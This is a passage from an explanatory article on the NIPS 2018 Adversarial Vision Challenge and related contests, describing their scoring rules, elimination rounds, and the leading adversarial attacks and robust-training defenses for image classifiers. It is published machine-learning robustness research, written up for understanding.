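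| 5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Median | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | **1.6** |

The smallest distances, in order, are 0, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1 and 5.2, so the model's score is the median, 1.6. The best single attack, A, has a median of 1.9. The model's score is lower because, on each of the four images the model had classified correctly, some other attack found a smaller change than A. In the real contest, A's score would be the median of its distances across all five models. D's failure has little effect on its score, because the median does not depend on how far the largest values lie from the middle.

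The model score is closely related to the all-or-nothing score of CAAD 2018. If the five attacks had an L2 budget of 1.5, the model in the example would withstand all of them on images 3, 4 and 5, for an all-or-nothing score of 60%. With a budget of 2, it would withstand all of them only on images 3 and 4, for a score of 40%. The model score of 1.6 is the budget at which the all-or-nothing score falls below 50%. Weak attacks therefore could not raise a defense's score in this contest either.

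Because misclassified photographs scored zero, accuracy on clean images mattered. A model that got more than half of them wrong would score zero overall, however well it resisted attacks on the others. A model that got 30% wrong would start with 30 zeros in every 100 images, and its score would be roughly the distance at which the attacks fooled it on another 20. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so defenders had to weigh that loss against the gain in robustness.

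### How the organizers found the top fives

The two formulas depend on each other, because the five best attacks determine the five best models and vice versa. During the contest, the organizers avoided this problem by holding both groups fixed for weeks at a time. They tested each new submission against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images and updated the top fives in two development rounds. The proposal had called for an update every two weeks and allowed one submission per track per day, a limit the organizers raised to five.

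Testing every attack against every model would have avoided the circularity altogether, but at a high cost. For 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, the models would have to answer two billion queries:

$$100 \times 100 \times 200 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.04\ \text{s} = 8 \times 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 925\ \text{GPU-days}$$

The organizers instead ran a series of elimination rounds. They first tested every pairing of model and attack on ten images, kept the better half of each group, and tested the survivors on 20 images. Each round left a quarter of the pairings, so the next could use more images and still require less computation. They continued until ten models and ten attacks remained, then ran all 100 pairings on the full set.

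| Stage | Models × attacks | Images | Queries | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 100 × 100 | 200 | 2 billion | 925 |
| Round 1 | 100 × 100 | 10 | 100 million | 46 |
| Round 2 | 50 × 50 | 20 | 50 million | 23 |
| Full test of the last ten | 10 × 10 | 200 | 20 million | 9 |

Brendel and colleagues estimated the total at no more than 82 GPU-days, which leaves about four for the intermediate rounds. The submission system closed for 72 hours each time, so the organizers would have needed at least 28 GPUs running in parallel to finish the maximum workload. Amazon donated cloud computing worth $65,000. The final evaluation followed the same procedure but used 500 images for the last stage. The organizers announced the results on 9 November 2018, eight days after the deadline.

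Ten images give only a rough estimate of a median, so an entry near the middle of the field could be eliminated by bad luck, though one of the best entries was unlikely to drop into the lower half. A more serious problem was that the procedure eliminated specialized attacks. An attack that broke one unusual defense completely but did badly against the others would have a poor median and be eliminated early, so the unusual defense would not face it in the last stage. Even among the top five models, success against a single one affected only a fifth of an attack's distances. Attackers at NIPS 2017 had the same reason to ignore unusual defenses. Queries reduced the problem, because one general-purpose attack could use them to adapt to each model, but they did not remove it.

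### Defenses that the rules excluded

Every model had to be stateless, meaning it classified each image without any memory of earlier ones. An attack with 1,000 queries sends the model many slightly different versions of the same photograph, so a model with a memory could store the original and give its label to any similar image that arrived later. The organizers wanted to rule out this trick, although the operator of a real service could watch for suspicious series of queries.

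Models also had to be deterministic, always returning the same label for the same image. This excluded the random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues had used to come second in 2017, and Moraes's random-noise defense, which had the highest worst-case score that year. The rule made distances easier to measure. If a model's answers vary at random near a class boundary, an attacker cannot tell from one query which side an image is on, and an image that fooled the model once may not fool it again.

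The rules still allowed fixed noise, and one of the organizers' own baselines was a ResNet-18 with noise that they had drawn once and then frozen. A defender could also have resized every image in the same way, but an attacker's queries would have gone through the same resizing, so any change that fooled the model would already have survived it. Denoisers and median filters were allowed because they were fixed operations too. The rules excluded randomized defenses, which had been among the most successful in 2017, so the final standings contain no evidence about them.

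The organizers ran each model and attack pair in its own isolated network, where the two could exchange only images and labels. Teams had to publish their code to qualify for the final.

### Participation and standings

The model track had 352 participants, the non-targeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions. About 2,000 of these were models, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the winning defense. Participants in the model track therefore averaged between five and six submissions, each scored on the same 200 validation images. Teams could have tuned their models to those images, so the organizers had good reason to use new ones in the final.

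Teams are unlikely to have entered for the money. The announced prizes were $250 in cloud computing credits for each of the top 20 teams in every track, based on the standings on 28 September, almost five weeks before the deadline.

| Place | Robust model | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

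Petuum-CMU came from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. JeromeR consisted of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montreal. These two teams took six of the nine places. Both trained robust networks and used such networks as surrogates for their attacks, so success in one track helped them in the others.

Wilson and csy530216 were both from Tsinghua University. One member of csy530216, Yinpeng Dong, had belonged to TSAIL in the two earlier contests. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, competed as ttbrunner. Degurechaff, the team of Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang, placed fourth in both attack tracks, according to their research group, TJUMM.

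Two of the three leading models came from teams whose own attacks were also in the non-targeted top five. Such a team could have designed its attack to be weak against its own model, but it would have gained little, because the model's score used the smallest distance that any of the five attacks found for each image.

The leaderboard on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* no longer shows names but still lists the five best scores: 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. The second attack needed changes 2.4% larger than the first, and the third needed changes about 30% larger than the second. The best score, a distance of 1.6, would change each pixel value by 3.7 levels out of 255 if spread evenly across the image.

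Results worsened quickly below the leaders. *Guessing Smart*, the paper on ttbrunner's attack, describes a dummy entry that tried only random smooth patterns and used no surrogate model. The entry made the top ten of the non-targeted track with a median distance of 4.28, more than two and a half times the winner's.

Targeted attacks needed much larger changes. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports a median distance of 9.5 for ttbrunner's second-placed attack, measured on 200 images against the five best models at the time. The Boundary Attack, an earlier decision-based method that the organizers supplied as a baseline, needed a median distance of 20.2 under the same conditions.

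Zhang and colleagues report that their model beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, but the rules ranked models by the median. The two can differ considerably. In the invented example above, doubling the distance for image 4 from 5.2 to 10.4 would raise the mean from 2.02 to 3.06 and leave the median at 1.6. Zhang and colleagues may have used "mean" loosely for the official score, or they may have averaged the distances themselves. Petuum-CMU finished first in either case, but the size of its lead in the official score is uncertain.

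The organizers also ran the five winning non-targeted attacks against two of their baseline models, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Fooling any of the three winning defenses required substantially larger changes to the images than fooling either baseline. The changes were still too small to mislead a person. In the organizers' examples, they are hard to see in a photograph of a parking meter but clearly visible in photographs of a lighthouse and a bus, though both objects are still easy to recognize.

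## How the leading entries in the Adversarial Vision Challenge worked

The leading attacks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge differed mainly in how much they relied on surrogate models versus label queries. The three leading defenses were all networks trained on adversarial examples, and attackers did best with surrogates trained in a similar way.

### The Boundary Attack

Three of the four attacks described below build on the Boundary Attack, one of the organizers' baselines. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed it for attackers who see only labels. Most attacks start at the original image and move away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves toward the original. In a non-targeted attack, the starting image can be random noise. In a targeted attack, it is a photograph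 of the target class. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. It adds random noise, scaled to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and adjusts the result so that this distance stays the same.
2. It moves the image toward the original by a small fraction ε of the distance.
3. It keeps the new image if the model still gives a suitable wrong label, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

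The attack follows a random walk along the boundary where the label changes, gradually getting closer to the original. If the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the sideways step size δ is too large for the local curvature, and the attack reduces it. The attack adjusts the step size ε in a similar way and stops when ε approaches zero.

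On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, but it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image. The contest allowed only 1,000, so the leading teams had to choose their search directions much better than at random.

### JeromeR's search along surrogate directions

JeromeR, the attack that won the non-targeted track, ran two gradient methods on each of 11 surrogate networks to get 22 directions per image. Five of the networks had ordinary training, four had adversarial training with the team's own method, and two had ensemble adversarial training.

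One method was the L2 version of FGSM, which follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The other was Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. For each direction *g*, scaled to length 1, the attack looked for the smallest λ at which the target model mislabeled *x* + λ*g*. It started with a small λ, increased it exponentially until the label changed, and then narrowed the range by binary search.

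Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 2.13 and the search starts at 0.1, doubling each time. The model gives the right label at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 but a wrong one at 3.2, so after six queries the boundary must be between 1.6 and 3.2. Six more queries, at 2.4, 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.15 and 2.125, narrow this to between 2.125 and 2.15. The search in this direction has taken 12 queries and found an adversarial example at a distance of 2.15.

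At that rate, all 22 directions would take 264 queries and leave 736. JeromeR used the remaining queries for a Boundary Attack that started from the best example found so far. This is a much better starting point than random noise because the change to the image is already small, and the attack only has to reduce it slightly.

The team's published pseudocode completes the search along each direction, even if an earlier direction has already given a better result. One query at the best distance so far would usually be enough to reject a worse direction. *ADBA* (2024) describes a later attack that uses a similar shortcut, comparing two directions at an estimated boundary distance instead of locating both boundaries exactly.

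The method worked less well for targeted attacks. Often none of the directions led to the target class, and the attack then returned a training photograph of that class. The method still came third in the targeted attack track.

### The DDN attack

Finding the nearest adversarial example is harder than finding the most damaging one within a fixed budget, because the attacker has to minimize the change while keeping the label wrong. The Carlini–Wagner attack combines the two goals in one loss, with a constant *C* that sets their relative weight. If *C* is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Rony and colleagues found that the best value for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, so the attack has to search for it for each image.

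DDN avoids the constant by handling the direction and length of the change separately. In the non-targeted version, step *k* is:

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)\rVert_2}$$

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x_{k-1} \text{ is adversarial}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

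$$x_k = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \varepsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_k}{\lVert\delta_k\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here ε*ₖ* is the current length of the change, not a fixed budget. The first line turns the change toward the gradient. The second shortens it if the previous image fooled the model and lengthens it if not. The third places the new image at that distance from the original, before clipping.

Rony and colleagues used a starting length of 1 and γ = 0.05. If the nearest boundary is 1.6 away, the length first exceeds that distance after about ten steps, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. After that, the image moves back and forth across the boundary while the gradient keeps improving the direction. If every step succeeds, 100 steps reduce the length to about 0.006, close to the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent.

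In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with full access to Inception v3, DDN with 100 steps succeeded on 99.6% of images, with a mean L2 distance of 0.38, and took about ten minutes. The full Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, but its mean distance was 0.47 and it took more than 35 hours. DDN's speed made it practical to run on many surrogates and to use during training.

### Petuum-CMU's robust surrogates

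Petuum-CMU won the targeted track with a simpler attack. It trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 with TRADES, the training method behind its winning defense, and averaged their logits. Its non-targeted attack, which came third, used one ResNet-34 trained the same way.

The attack used PGD, FGSM and DeepFool on these surrogates to make three candidate images. It then submitted the candidates to the target model and kept the successful one closest to the original image. The team used several methods because defenses might be weak in different ways on different classes.

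The published attack queries the target model only to label the three finished candidates. It is therefore close to a pure transfer attack, and its success must have come mostly from the surrogates. The team found that a good surrogate needed high accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and that balancing the two improved transfer.

### An evolutionary search in fewer dimensions

The team csy530216, by contrast, used almost all of its queries to search. Its attack, which came second in the non-targeted track, used a surrogate, the organizers' adversarially trained ResNet-50, only to make the starting image. From there, it used a random walk similar to the Boundary Attack. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*.

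They prove that plain random noise almost never brings an image closer to the original when the image has many pixel values. Suppose the noise is a tenth as long as the current distance, *d*. Most of the noise points sideways, so the image gets closer only if the part that points toward the original is longer than *d*/200. With 12,288 pixel values, that part is typically about *d*/1,100 long, and it reaches 5.5 times that length less than once in 50 million draws. The attack therefore includes a deliberate step toward the original, as the Boundary Attack does.

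The team's main change was to search in fewer dimensions. It drew noise on a grid of 10 × 10 points with three color values each, enlarged this smoothly to 40 × 40 pixels, and placed it in the center of the 64 × 64 image. This left 300 numbers to search instead of 12,288. The team assumed that changes to the main object would help most, that the object would be near the center, and that smooth noise would give better search directions.

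The attack also learned from its successes. It is a simplified form of CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that produces random variations of a solution and adapts their distribution to those that work. In the version the team used, each solution has one variation, and the better of the two survives. After each success with noise *z*, the attack updates two quantities for every coordinate *i*:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,p_i + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\;\frac{z_i}{\sigma}, \qquad C_{ii} \leftarrow (1-c_{cov})\,C_{ii} + c_{cov}\,p_i^2$$

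The value *pᵢ* is a running record of successful moves in which older moves count less, σ sets the size of the noise, and *Cᵢᵢ* is the variance of future noise in that coordinate. If successful moves keep changing one coordinate in the same direction, the attack makes larger changes there. A full covariance matrix would also include how the coordinates vary together, but with 300 coordinates it would have 45,150 distinct entries, far too many to learn from 1,000 labels.

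The attack adjusted the step toward the original to keep its success rate near one in five. At that rate, 1,000 queries give about 200 updates to the variances. The team set *c*₍cov₎ to 0.001, so the starting variance would still have a weight of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, at the end. The variances therefore had little time to adapt, and the smaller search space probably mattered more in the contest.

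### ttbrunner's biased Boundary Attack

The ttbrunner team, second in the targeted track, kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but biased it toward promising directions. The team first replaced the independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to imitate natural textures. They had noticed that the best defenses of NIPS 2017 removed fine noise, and expected smooth patterns to survive better.

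The second change was to add a gradient from surrogate models. At each step, the attack removed the part of the gradient that pointed directly toward or away from the original, because the sideways step has to keep the distance constant. It then mixed the rest, η₍PG₎, with the random direction η:

$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

Both directions have length 1, and the team set *w* to 0.5. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so an equal mixture lies at about 45 degrees to each. The attack therefore follows the surrogate's gradient only in part and keeps trying different directions around it. A misleading surrogate slows this search, but it might make a pure transfer attack fail completely.

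*Guessing Smart* reports that Perlin noise reduced the Boundary Attack's median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and that surrogate gradients reduced it further to 9.5. The original attack adjusted its step sizes based on estimated success rates, but 1,000 queries were too few to estimate those rates reliably. The team's version instead shortened the steps after repeated failures and restored them after a success.

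The team learned from other participants that hardly any of the winning models used denoisers, so its original explanation, that smooth noise survives filtering, does not explain the gain from Perlin noise. Perlin noise may instead have helped by leaving fewer directions to search, as csy530216's coarse grid did.

### Why robust surrogates helped

All four teams used at least one adversarially trained surrogate. Rony and Hafemann, who made up JeromeR, titled their conference talk "Improving attack transferability with adversarially trained surrogate models". In their example, the target was an adversarially trained DenseNet-161. Moving along the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 reached the target's decision boundary at a much shorter distance than moving along the gradient of an ordinary ResNet-101.

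ttbrunner's results point the same way. In a separate test on ImageNet with 15,000 queries, adding gradients from an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 to the basic Boundary Attack raised its success rate only from 33% to 38%. In the contest, the surrogates included the organizers' adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the gradients cut the distance by more than a third. The tests differ in other ways, but the team also thought that the stronger surrogates might explain the larger gain.

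Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on surrogate networks, with a budget of about 8, and used the resulting images to attack a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. That network was 84.4% accurate when the surrogate had ordinary training but only 66.0% accurate when the surrogate had been trained with TRADES. When they attacked the TRADES network instead, it was 87.6% accurate with an ordinary surrogate and 70.1% accurate with Mądry and colleagues' network as the surrogate.

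Later work found the same effect on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained many network designs both normally and adversarially, then attacked them at a budget of 16. Adversarially trained targets were 48.1% accurate on attacks made with normally trained surrogates and 13.2% accurate on attacks made with adversarially trained ones. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested newer defenses at a budget of only 4 and found a much smaller advantage. Robust surrogates raised the average attack success rate against robust targets by 6.5 percentage points.

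One explanation is that robust networks rely on similar features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes that defenses of the same type remain sensitive to changes in the same parts of an image, so changes designed to fool one are likely to affect the others. This fits the organizers' observation that targeted attacks on the three winning defenses produced recognizable features of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza. A robust network is unaffected by much of the fine noise that fools an ordinary one, so an attacker has to change features that other robust networks also use.

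However, a more robust surrogate isn't necessarily better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and found no consistent relationship between a model's rank and how well attacks transferred from it. The contest teams had reason to prefer adversarially trained surrogates to ordinary ones, but choosing the most robust of them might not have helped further.

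### The winning defense and TRADES

Petuum-CMU's defense used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates two causes of error. A classifier can get an image wrong before anyone has changed it, or it can get the image right but so close to a class boundary that a permitted change makes it wrong. Zhang and colleagues call the second case boundary error, and the two add up to the total error under attack:

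$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

If a model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images and an attacker can push another 30 across a boundary, its robust error is 50%. Neither count changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training cannot minimize them directly. TRADES instead minimizes a loss with one term for each:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

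Here *f*_θ(*x*) is the network's prediction and *L* is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from the desired one. The first term compares the prediction for the clean image with the true label. The second compares the same prediction with the one for *x*′, the altered image within the budget whose prediction differs most from it. Lowering the second term makes the predictions change less around each image, which pushes the class boundaries away from the image.

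The loss in Mądry and colleagues' method has one term, which compares the prediction for the altered image with the true label. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 on the altered one. Their loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. In TRADES, the first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The second term is −(0.9 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.5), which is also 0.69, but it would be 0.33 if the network gave the correct class 0.9 on both images. TRADES can therefore give accuracy and consistency different weights, which is impossible with a single term.

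To find *x*′, TRADES uses PGD without the true label:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x' + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')))\big)$$

Π stands for moving the image back within the budget, and η is the step size. The search cannot start at *x* itself because the two predictions are identical there, so the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. TRADES first adds a very small amount of random noise, then takes several steps before updating the network's weights.

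The parameter λ balances the two terms, and a smaller λ gives more weight to robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested its effect by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacking it with white-box PGD at a budget of about 8.

| 1/λ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. Being able to choose this balance was useful because the contest scored every misclassified clean photograph as a distance of zero.

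TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, which the organizers had used to train their ResNet-50 baseline. Both methods penalize differences between a network's outputs for clean and altered images. Logit pairing uses the true label to find the altered image and then penalizes the squared difference between the logits, while TRADES uses one loss for both steps.

For the contest, Petuum-CMU trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 independently and added their logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. The team also enlarged the training set from 100,000 images to 550,000 by adding altered copies.

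### Wilson's transferred examples and mutual training

The Wilson team, which came second, trained on both white-box and transferred adversarial examples. The white-box examples came from running PGD with a random start on the network being trained. To make the transferred examples, the team first trained a network on white-box examples alone, then attacked it using gradients from three ordinary networks (a VGG11, an Inception v4 and the organizers' ResNet-18).

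The transfer attack took repeated L2 steps and stopped as soon as the robust network gave a wrong label. Easy images might need one step and difficult ones many, so the strength of each adversarial example depended on the image. The team tried many versions without early stopping, but none improved the defense. Ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, had used randomized variants of FGSM with at most two steps.

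Wilson also developed mutual adversarial training, in which several networks learn from one another. One network receives an adversarial image while the others receive the clean version. Training then penalizes the difference between the first network's prediction and the average prediction of the others:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_{-i}(x)\;\big\|\;p_i(x^{adv})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. *pᵢ* is the prediction of the network under attack, and *p̄*₋ᵢ is the average prediction of the other networks. The networks take turns being attacked for every batch. As in TRADES, the aim is to make the prediction on an altered image match one on the clean image, but here the clean prediction comes from the other networks.

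The technique looked promising on CIFAR-10 but brought only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet, so it probably explains little of the team's result. The final entry combined two ResNet-18 networks and an Inception v4. The team trained one ResNet with normal adversarial training and the other two networks with mutual training. According to Brendel and colleagues, combining them mainly restored some of the accuracy on clean images that was lost in adversarial training. Wilson ran all its experiments on a single consumer graphics card, whereas the winner of CAAD 2018 had used 128 processors for the larger images of ImageNet.

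### JeromeR's training on the nearest adversarial example

JeromeR, in third place, used the DDN attack to make its training examples. Mądry and colleagues train on the change that raises the loss most within a budget. JeromeR instead trained on the smallest change that produced a wrong label:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_j\, P(j \mid x+\delta) \neq y$$

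If the change that produced the adversarial example was longer than 2.0, the team shortened it to 2.0 and kept its direction. When the nearest adversarial example was 0.8 away, the network trained on that example, which lay just across the decision boundary. When it was 3.0 away, the network trained on an image two-thirds of the way there, which it normally still classified correctly. Training therefore concentrated on the nearest part of the boundary and pushed it outward.

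This goal closely matched the contest's scoring, which measured the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example that any leading attack could find. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of training on the worst case, but note that Mądry and colleagues also rely on an approximate attack in practice. Rony's group therefore compared the two methods by experiment.

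The defense was a single ResNeXt-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then adversarially trained for nine passes over Tiny ImageNet using only altered images.

All three leading defenses used forms of adversarial training. None relied on cleaning the input, although the rules allowed fixed denoisers and median filters. Such filters were less useful than in NIPS 2017 because attackers could use their queries to discard any change that a filter removed.

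## The same defenses under other scoring rules and newer transfer attacks

A defense can have a high average score and fail almost completely against one attack. Suppose four attacks each alter the same 100 images. Defense A classifies 99 of them correctly under each of the first three attacks but only 20 under the fourth. Defense B classifies 75 correctly under every attack.

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst case | All-or-nothing |
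|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 99 | 99 | 20 | 79.25 | 20 | 17 to 20 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 to 75 |

A has the better average and B the better worst case. B's all-or-nothing score depends on whether the attacks fool it on the same images. Each attack fools B on 25 images. If they are always the same 25, B classifies the other 75 correctly under all four attacks and scores 75. If the four sets of 25 don't overlap, no image survives all four attacks and B scores 0. A must score between 17 and 20, because 20 images survive the fourth attack and the first three can fool it on at most three of those. B could therefore finish well ahead of A under this rule, or behind it.

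The average also depends on how many weak attacks people enter. If only attacks 3 and 4 take part, A averages 59.5 and loses to B. Adding attack 2 raises A's average to 72.7, and adding attack 1 raises it to 79.25, which puts A ahead. A's worst-case score is 20 in all three cases.

### Worst-case scores in NIPS 2017

After the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues computed a worst-case score for each defense. In the notation used for the official scores, it is:

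$$S_{\text{worst}}(d) = \min_{a\in A}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

The table lists both this score and the official average for the five best defenses, the defense with the highest worst-case score, and the public ensemble-trained network that the organizers entered as a baseline.

| Place | Defense | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
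| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Public Inception ResNet v2 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Ranking by worst-case score reverses the order of the top four defenses. The winner made 33,956 errors in total, and 4,408 of them, or 13%, came from one of the 145 attacks. That attack lowered its official score by only about 0.6 percentage points. Moraes's defense made 92,989 errors, almost three times as many, but no single attack caused more than 2,321 of them.

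Without Moraes's random noise, the public network classified only 1.9% of images correctly under the attack that hurt it most, so this very simple change made a large difference. But a worst-case score covers only the attacks that people entered, and most attackers prepared for the public network and had little reason to prepare for a version with random noise. The 53.6% is therefore an upper limit on the defense's accuracy against an attacker using the best method available.

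For a non-targeted attack, the worst case is its success rate against the defense that resisted it best.

| Place | Non-targeted attack | Average success | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | FGSM (baseline) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The five averages are within three percentage points of one another, but the worst cases differ by more than 20. FGSM's worst case of 1.7% is about a good defense's error rate on unaltered images, so FGSM had almost no effect on at least one defense.

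TSAIL's attack probably did worst against TSAIL's own defense. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack under the contest's settings. It succeeded 13.6% of the time against that defense, which matches its lowest official success rate against any defense. TSAIL had trained its denoisers on similar attacks.

### A ranking that weights the opponents

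One participant published another ranking, similar to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that ranks highly. In the same way, fooling a strong defense can count for more than fooling a weak one. The ranking appeared on the contest platform Kaggle under the username anlthms, which Anil Thomas, who placed third in the defense track, also used for his code.

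Neither Kurakin and colleagues nor Akiba gives the formula, but an invented example shows how such a ranking can work. Two attacks, X and Y, are tested against two weak defenses, P and Q, and a strong one, R. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent.

| | P | Q | R | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 38 |
| Attack Y | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
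| Defense's average accuracy | 15 | 15 | 65 | | |

X wins on the plain average because it never fails against the two weak defenses. The weighted average uses each defense's accuracy as its weight, so R counts more than four times as much as P or Q, and Y wins easily. The next round would rescore the defenses, weighting each attack by its new score. Repeating this until the scores settle produces a ranking in which results against strong attacks and strong defenses count most.

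A weak defense counts for less than a strong one in this kind of ranking, but many weak defenses together can still change the result. With ten more copies of P and the same weights, X's weighted average would rise from 38 to 76, ahead of Y's 67.

The participant's analysis moved iwiwi from fourth place to first. Akiba, who was on the team, concludes that its attack was especially effective against the top defenses. iwiwi also had the lowest worst-case score of the five leading attacks, but that score depends on a single defense. An attack can fail against one unusual defense and still do better than its rivals against most of the strong ones.

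### The 2017 winner under the 2018 rule

The worst-case scores are also upper limits on what the 2017 defenses could have scored under CAAD 2018's all-or-nothing rule. With the same images, attacks and budgets, TSAIL's defense would have scored at most 11.8%, at least 83 percentage points lower than under the 2017 rule.

Xie and colleagues tested the same defense under conditions closer to those of the 2018 contest. They ran the five best attacks of 2017 on the ImageNet validation set with a perturbation budget of 32 and applied the all-or-nothing rule. They did the same for their own adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks.

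| Defense | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|
| TSAIL's 2017 defense | 0.04% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defense, without its two most damaging attacks | 13.4% |
| ResNet-152, no added blocks | 43.1% |
| With four blocks that do no denoising | 44.1% |
| With four denoising blocks, simple local filters | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four denoising blocks, non-local means | 46.2% to 46.4% |
| With non-local denoising after every residual block | 49.5% |

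A score of 0.04% corresponds to about 20 of the 50,000 validation images. The attacks by iwiwi and toshi_k hurt TSAIL's defense most, although they had placed only fourth and fifth in the non-targeted track. This result supports Akiba's view of his team's attack, and it comes from a group that had no stake in that attack.

The drop from 95.3% to 0.04% reflects several changes in the test. The budget of 32 was twice the largest used to train TSAIL's denoisers, and ordinary ImageNet photographs are harder to classify than the ones the contest used. But Xie and colleagues had also trained their networks with a budget of 16, so the doubled budget alone does not explain why those networks still classified over 40% of images correctly when TSAIL's defense classified almost none.

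Xie and colleagues' networks had another advantage. The 2017 attackers had computed their changes on public networks, including ones that TSAIL used in its defense, but they could not have used the ResNet-152, which did not exist yet. A fairer comparison would have included attacks with an adversarially trained ResNet among the surrogates, since such surrogates transferred much better to robust networks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Xie and colleagues also chose and ran the test themselves. CAAD 2018 provides more independent evidence, because a similar network scored 50.6% there against 48 attacks, some of them new, from other teams.

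Most of the gain came from adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks scored 43 percentage points higher than TSAIL's defense, and the best denoising design added another 6.4. Blocks with local filters, such as a mean or median over neighboring positions, did no better than blocks with no filter. Only non-local means, which averages over the whole feature map, clearly helped against these attacks.

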